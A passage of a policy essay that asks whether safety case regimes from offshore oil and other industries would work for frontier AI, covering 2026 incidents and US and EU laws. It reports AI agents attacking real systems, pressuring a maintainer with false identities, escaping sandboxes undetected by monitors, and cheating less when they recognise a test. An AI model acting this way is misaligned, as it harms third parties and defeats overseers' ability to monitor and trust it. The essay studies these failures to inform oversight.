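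Anthropic's first explanation was also too favourable. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently thought the targets were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards this belief. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

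This matters for the August argument, which treats models' poor ability to hide their reasoning as a reason for confidence. Mythos 5 did not need to hide its reasoning. It openly wrote that it was in a simulation, and when Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they found no real harm because of this statement and would have missed the incident. In the same tests, however, new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters on a publicly released model would have stopped the three main incidents.

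The incidents weaken Claims 2 and 5 but do not contradict the report's headline rating, because none of them was a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known kinds of misalignment could be.

In another failure, a safeguard was not running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic's February risk report fell within that period, and the company later downgraded its safety verdict. HSE found the same kind of problem on North Sea platforms, where operators described equipment in their safety cases but did not keep it in working order.

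### AISI's test in July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July, AI agents attacked real people and organisations during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The counts below combine AISI's *Incident Report* with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

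| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

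AISI had judged that the hazard of open internet access was acceptable for earlier models. It admitted that it had not revisited this judgement quickly enough as models improved. An expiry condition like the one in Buhl and colleagues' example might have prompted AISI to reconsider, if somebody had been responsible for enforcing it.

The incident also shows that some precursors in AI are frequent enough to study. If a new safeguard cut the share of Mythos 5 runs with unsanctioned actions from 21% to 10.5%, researchers would need about 185 runs with it and 185 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. They would also have to prevent the runs from influencing each other. In AISI's test, one agent left instructions on a public website that later agents found and used, so the nine runs were not independent.

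### OpenAI's agents

Anthropic began its search because an OpenAI agent under testing had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models also compromised accounts on four other online services, according to TechSpot.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) had already catalogued cases of agents knowingly exceeding their instructions, including by breaking out of the isolated environments meant to contain them. METR did not predict the attack on Hugging Face, but its findings made an attack of that kind foreseeable. OpenAI was still caught unawares, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The earlier warning came from an outside organisation's collection of incidents rather than from a company's argument that its agents were safe.

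OpenAI has since published other instances of its agents misbehaving, and it let METR attack its internal monitoring system as an exercise. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only read a description of the system would probably have missed at least some of them.

### What the companies changed

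So far, the best evidence that an AI safety argument or its review had any effect is a recorded change. Most changes that followed METR's reviews were to documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic revised the pilot report several times during the process. Anthropic also sent METR a second version of the Opus 4.6 report on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected the public report to change accordingly.

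The February Risk Report went through the same process, with less success. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR considered the planned revisions to that section and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Correcting a miscounted survey answer makes a document more accurate without making a model safer. HSE's reviews in the North Sea, by comparison, led to some changes in equipment as well as in documents.

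There is no clear sign yet that METR's October review changed any of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators much more access, but it announced this before METR published the review, so the published criticism cannot have caused the decision.

Preparing for outside scrutiny did help Anthropic find one hazard. While gathering material to send to METR, its staff found a set of transcripts that their first search had missed, which included the January break-in. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. HSE had argued that offshore operators fixed problems because they knew an assessor would look, and Anthropic's discovery is a documented example of a similar effect. But METR was preparing to investigate the incidents, not to review a safety argument.

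The incidents themselves led to much larger changes:

- Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, according to Forkast.
- It added monitoring, strengthened its test environments and set new requirements for outside partners, and described many of these changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- It added a pre-release test with a badly configured exercise that has no permitted solution. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.
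- AISI stopped giving agents internet access by default in its cyber tests and began building monitoring that can block actions during a run.

Some of these changes to practice may well prevent accidents. But they came after harm or a near miss, and a safety case is supposed to prompt such changes beforehand.

### Releases delayed or withheld

No AI company is known to have cancelled a release because a reviewer rejected its safety argument. The nearest examples have other possible explanations.

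OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model on 7 August, after internal tests found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). OpenAI had classified the model as "Critical" for cybersecurity risk. The pause shows that a threshold in a safety framework can affect development, but a test result triggered it, not a flaw in a written argument. The pause was temporary. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* at the time that OpenAI still planned to release Astra widely, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

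Later in August OpenAI said it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and it delayed a model release, citing a safety review. These actions are closer to what a safety case regime should produce. But OpenAI was responding to the attack on Hugging Face, and might have ordered the same delay without having written a safety argument.

Anthropic withheld Model 2 from the public even though it rated the risk from its models as low, so a failed safety argument does not explain the decision. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have withheld the model because it suits only internal work, because it is too dangerous to release, or because a release could help competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has cited the delay of an earlier model, Mythos, as a safety measure that cost the company money.

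Anthropic's policy may now make a failed safety argument less likely to stop a release. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

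## Whether the conditions behind working regimes exist for frontier AI

None of the American or European laws on frontier AI makes a regulator's acceptance of a safety argument a condition of training or releasing a model. The incidents of 2026 therefore can't show how well a safety case regime for AI would work. But one can ask whether frontier AI has the features that made older regimes work, in the opinion of people who know them well. Hopkins, who blamed the Nimrod's safety case partly on the lack of an outside regulator, lists five:

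- **A hazard-management framework.** The company identifies every major hazard, chooses controls and makes sure they keep working.
- **A duty to make the case.** The company must explain its reasoning to a regulator, which accepts or rejects it.
- **A competent, independent and well-funded regulator.** Its staff can challenge the company's experts and check the controls on site.
- **Workforce involvement.** Employees help to develop the safety case, and inspectors consult their elected representatives.
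- **A general duty of care.** The company must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable, even where no specific rule applies.

Hopkins drew these features mainly from the British and Australian offshore regimes, and thinks a regime needs all five. No statistical test supports the list, so it is best treated as an informed hypothesis. Hopkins cites a 2006 study for HSE of Britain's onshore rules, which "found no direct evidence" that they were reducing the risk of major accidents, though the researchers would not have expected to detect an effect on such rare events. He therefore relies on expert opinion, including that of Wilkinson (2002), whose *Safety Cases: Success or Failure?* contains a similar list. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because both drew on the same regimes.

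### What the new laws require

Large AI developers have a hazard-management framework, at least on paper. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The law does not task any agency with accepting these documents (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A committee analysis for the California Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

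A summary can also leave out the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusion. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, so making an honest but weak argument would not normally break the law. If only the developer's staff use a model, as with Anthropic's Model 2, the developer sends the state a confidential summary of the risks, usually every three months.

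New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nothing about the model's safety. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day.

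An earlier version of the Act required an annual independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amending bill dropped this requirement. Illinois then adopted one in a law signed in July. Developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), beginning in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

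These audits test whether companies comply with their own standards, as NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. They could reveal that a company had not switched on a safeguard it promised, as when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not cover its contractors. They would not necessarily reveal that a framework's thresholds were set too high.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Before putting such a model on the European market, a company that has signed the code writes a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It sends the report to the EU's AI Office but can release the model without waiting for the office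 to accept it. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later.

| Law or proposal | Who examines the developer's safety argument | Who could refuse training or release because the argument is weak |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Nobody has to, though state offices receive summaries about internal use | Nobody |
| Illinois law | An auditor hired by the developer checks compliance with its framework | Nobody |
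| EU code of practice | The AI Office receives the full report | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can act afterwards |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | The US Department of Energy would test the model | Nobody, but a developer that did not take part could not release the model |
| British offshore law, for comparison | HSE | HSE |

The bill in the fourth row, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make outside testing compulsory. Testing by a government department would give the public evidence not selected by the developer. It would create a safety case regime only if the developer also had to argue that the results were good enough and somebody could reject that argument.

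### Expertise, authority and the duty of care

The third feature, a competent and independent regulator, is largely missing because different organisations hold the expertise and the authority. AISI has tested many frontier models but has no legal power to stop a release. METR can criticise a developer's argument, but only with the access the developer allows. California gave the role to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and New York created an office inside its financial regulator. Either could hire specialists, and New York will charge large developers for the office's costs, which partly answers Steinzor's objection about resources. Buhl and colleagues also list the capacity to review safety cases among the things governments and developers have yet to build.

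Employees have gained some protection but no formal role. California protects whistleblowers whose jobs include managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Illinois law also creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's amending bill has no such section. Whistleblowing helps once an employee has noticed a danger and decided to report it. Hopkins has a more routine role in mind, in which the people who run the system help write the argument and inspectors ask them whether it is true. In AI, those people would include the staff who set up test environments, who might know whether an internet connection was really closed.

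The American state laws impose no general duty of care. SB 53 and New York's amending bill mention "due care" only in their opening findings. SB 1047, the broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. Ordinary negligence law still applies, but courts mostly use it after somebody has suffered harm.

Hopkins uses BP's Texas City refinery to illustrate the problem. In 2009 OSHA proposed a further $87 million in fines, partly because existing relief valves did not meet an industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a "recommended practice". Under a general duty to reduce risk, the dispute would have been about whether BP could reasonably have upgraded the valves. An AI developer with a weak framework could make a similar reply, since it would have kept every commitment in it.

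### Hazards, speed and warning signs

Petrol vapour burns the same way at every depot, and engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves. Even so, Wilkinson found that companies sometimes drew conclusions from risk calculations that the data didn't support. Records for ordinary valves, for example, might not apply to the huge, individually made shutdown valves on platforms. One operator used a calculation to argue that a gas pipeline beside the living quarters needed no changes. Engineers disagreed, and the operator strengthened the blast walls and pipe supports and fitted a system to release the gas automatically.

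AI developers lack the failure records that established industries have, and they have less engineering experience to help them correct a bad calculation. Nobody knows how often training produces a model with a dangerous hidden flaw. According to Hopkins, British regulators responded to the limits of calculation by relying more on good industry practice. That works less well for AI, because good practice is only a few years old and there is no long accident record to show which practices prevent disasters.

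AI models also change faster than reviewers have worked so far. Anthropic's August argument described its models on 15 July. METR published its review 97 days later, on 20 October, and by 12 November Anthropic had published a system card for a newer model, Mythos 5.2. If a regulator had started on 15 July and taken as long as METR, the share of the period before the newer model that passed without a finished review would have been

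97 days ÷ 120 days ≈ 81%.

HSE took two and a half years to assess the first offshore safety cases, but that is only 10% of a platform's typical 25-year life. A regulator could reduce the delay by reviewing the arguments about monitoring and security once and reusing them for several models, but only if those arguments still held for the newer models.

Few precursors of AI accidents have an agreed definition, unlike offshore gas leaks. California's law defines four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside tests designed to provoke this behaviour and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers might therefore not have to report many of the near misses most useful for measuring safety. California will publish anonymised totals from 2027,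 so outsiders will not be able to compare developers.

### Models that notice tests

Unlike a corroded pipe under inspection, an AI model might behave better while it is being tested. This problem affects most AI safety arguments because their main evidence comes from tests.

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some were weakening faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

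Imagine a dangerous model that misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real but never in a run it recognises as a test. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, its chance of passing *n* independent runs without misbehaving is

*P*(clean record) = [1 − 0.1 × (1 − *a*)]^*n*.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance of a clean record over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
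| 96% | 67% |
| 100% | 100% |

If the model cannot recognise tests, 100 clean runs are excellent evidence that it is not dangerous in this way. If it recognises 96% of them, a dangerous model would usually pass all 100, and the evaluator would need about 25 times as many runs for equally strong evidence. If it recognises every test, more runs add no evidence.

The table exaggerates what AISI found, because a model can consider whether it is in a test without concluding that it is or changing its behaviour. The crucial unknown is how much its behaviour changes, if at all. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. Anthropic said little about whether those choices became better or worse.

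*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment covered one task and lasted a couple of days. If the result holds more widely, recognizable tests could understate cheating about fivefold. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to one company.

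A model's belief that it is in a test can also make it behave worse, as Anthropic's incidents showed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they replicated AISI's July incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real.

AISI's other results weaken the evidence from monitoring. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. Anthropic's August argument relied partly on its own models being poor at unwritten reasoning. A result for OpenAI's model does not refute that, but it shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date.

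AISI also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Because Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, undetected escapes occurred in at most about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Monitoring can still provide evidence for a safety case, but the case would have to state which model and which kinds of action the evidence covers.

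### The case for requiring safety cases now

Supporters argue that because the hazards are poorly understood, a developer should have to write down why its model is safe, which would expose gaps in its reasoning. According to Buhl and colleagues, a written argument is also flexible, because a developer can change its methods as the technology changes, while a detailed rule might soon be obsolete.

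The offshore record offers some support. Wilkinson describes a 1970s platform that had been modified to take an extra pipeline. While preparing the safety case, the operator realised that long stretches of pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million to correct this. Before HSE had examined their reports, some onshore companies found that they could store less of a dangerous substance. Hospital teams also found new hazards, although no regulator would read their safety cases. In a comparable example from AI, Anthropic discovered the January break-in while gathering material for METR.

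Supporters can also argue that reviewers learn by reviewing. According to Wilkinson, safety cases led HSE to reorganise its management, introduce deadlines and have colleagues check each other's decisions. If a government waits for a fully capable reviewer before requiring any safety arguments, reviewers may never gain the experience they need. But HSE already had experience regulating nuclear plants and chemical works when it took on offshore platforms.

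The claim that safety cases cost little beside the stakes depends on how large the risk is. Suppose a regime for AI cost £5 million a year, like the one on Britain's railways, and preventing a death is worth £1.5 million. To justify that cost by preventing a disaster that would kill 1,000 people, the regime would have to reduce the annual chance of it by

£5 million ÷ (1,000 × £1.5 million) = 1 in 300.

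For a disaster that would kill a million people, reducing the risk by 1 in 300,000 would be enough to justify the price. That price should seem very low to someone who puts the annual risk of such a disaster at 1%, but hard to justify on these grounds to someone who thinks developers already meet the one-in-ten-million target in Buhl and colleagues' example.

### The case for building the reviewer first

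Critics reply that requiring safety cases without a capable reviewer would produce only paperwork. Hopkins supports safety cases but warns that without expertise, acceptance becomes a formality. Critics can point to the Nimrod's unread reports, the unfinished assessment at Buncefield and the weakly enforced rules on health software in England.

Wilkinson gives another reason to doubt reviews based only on documents. Some well-run installations had poor safety cases, while some poor installations had safety cases that made them look better than they were. Assessors discovered this by comparing the documents with the installations. An AI regulator would need similar access to the models, monitoring systems and staff. It would also need to test whether a model behaved differently under evaluation, a problem HSE's inspectors did not have with physical equipment such as valves.

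Wilkinson thinks operators prepare a safety case rigorously because they know a competent regulator will challenge it. If so, critics can argue that the £6 million offshore repair is partly evidence for the value of a competent regulator, and that an AI law without one might not produce similar repairs.

The evidence that safety cases create false confidence mostly concerns documents that someone had approved. It is therefore a stronger reason not to let an unqualified agency approve safety cases than not to require developers to write and disclose them. A government could require the full argument now, pay outside experts to look for flaws in it, and wait to approve or reject it until its own staff could check the safeguards. Sujan and colleagues similarly recommended that hospitals use safety cases to describe risks before the cases become a regulatory test.

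Describing a risk did not make the hospitals remove it, so an AI law would also need deadlines for dealing with serious hazards. New York could take the first step without a new law, because its office can add reporting requirements. The office could ask developers for their risk summaries and the reasoning behind them.
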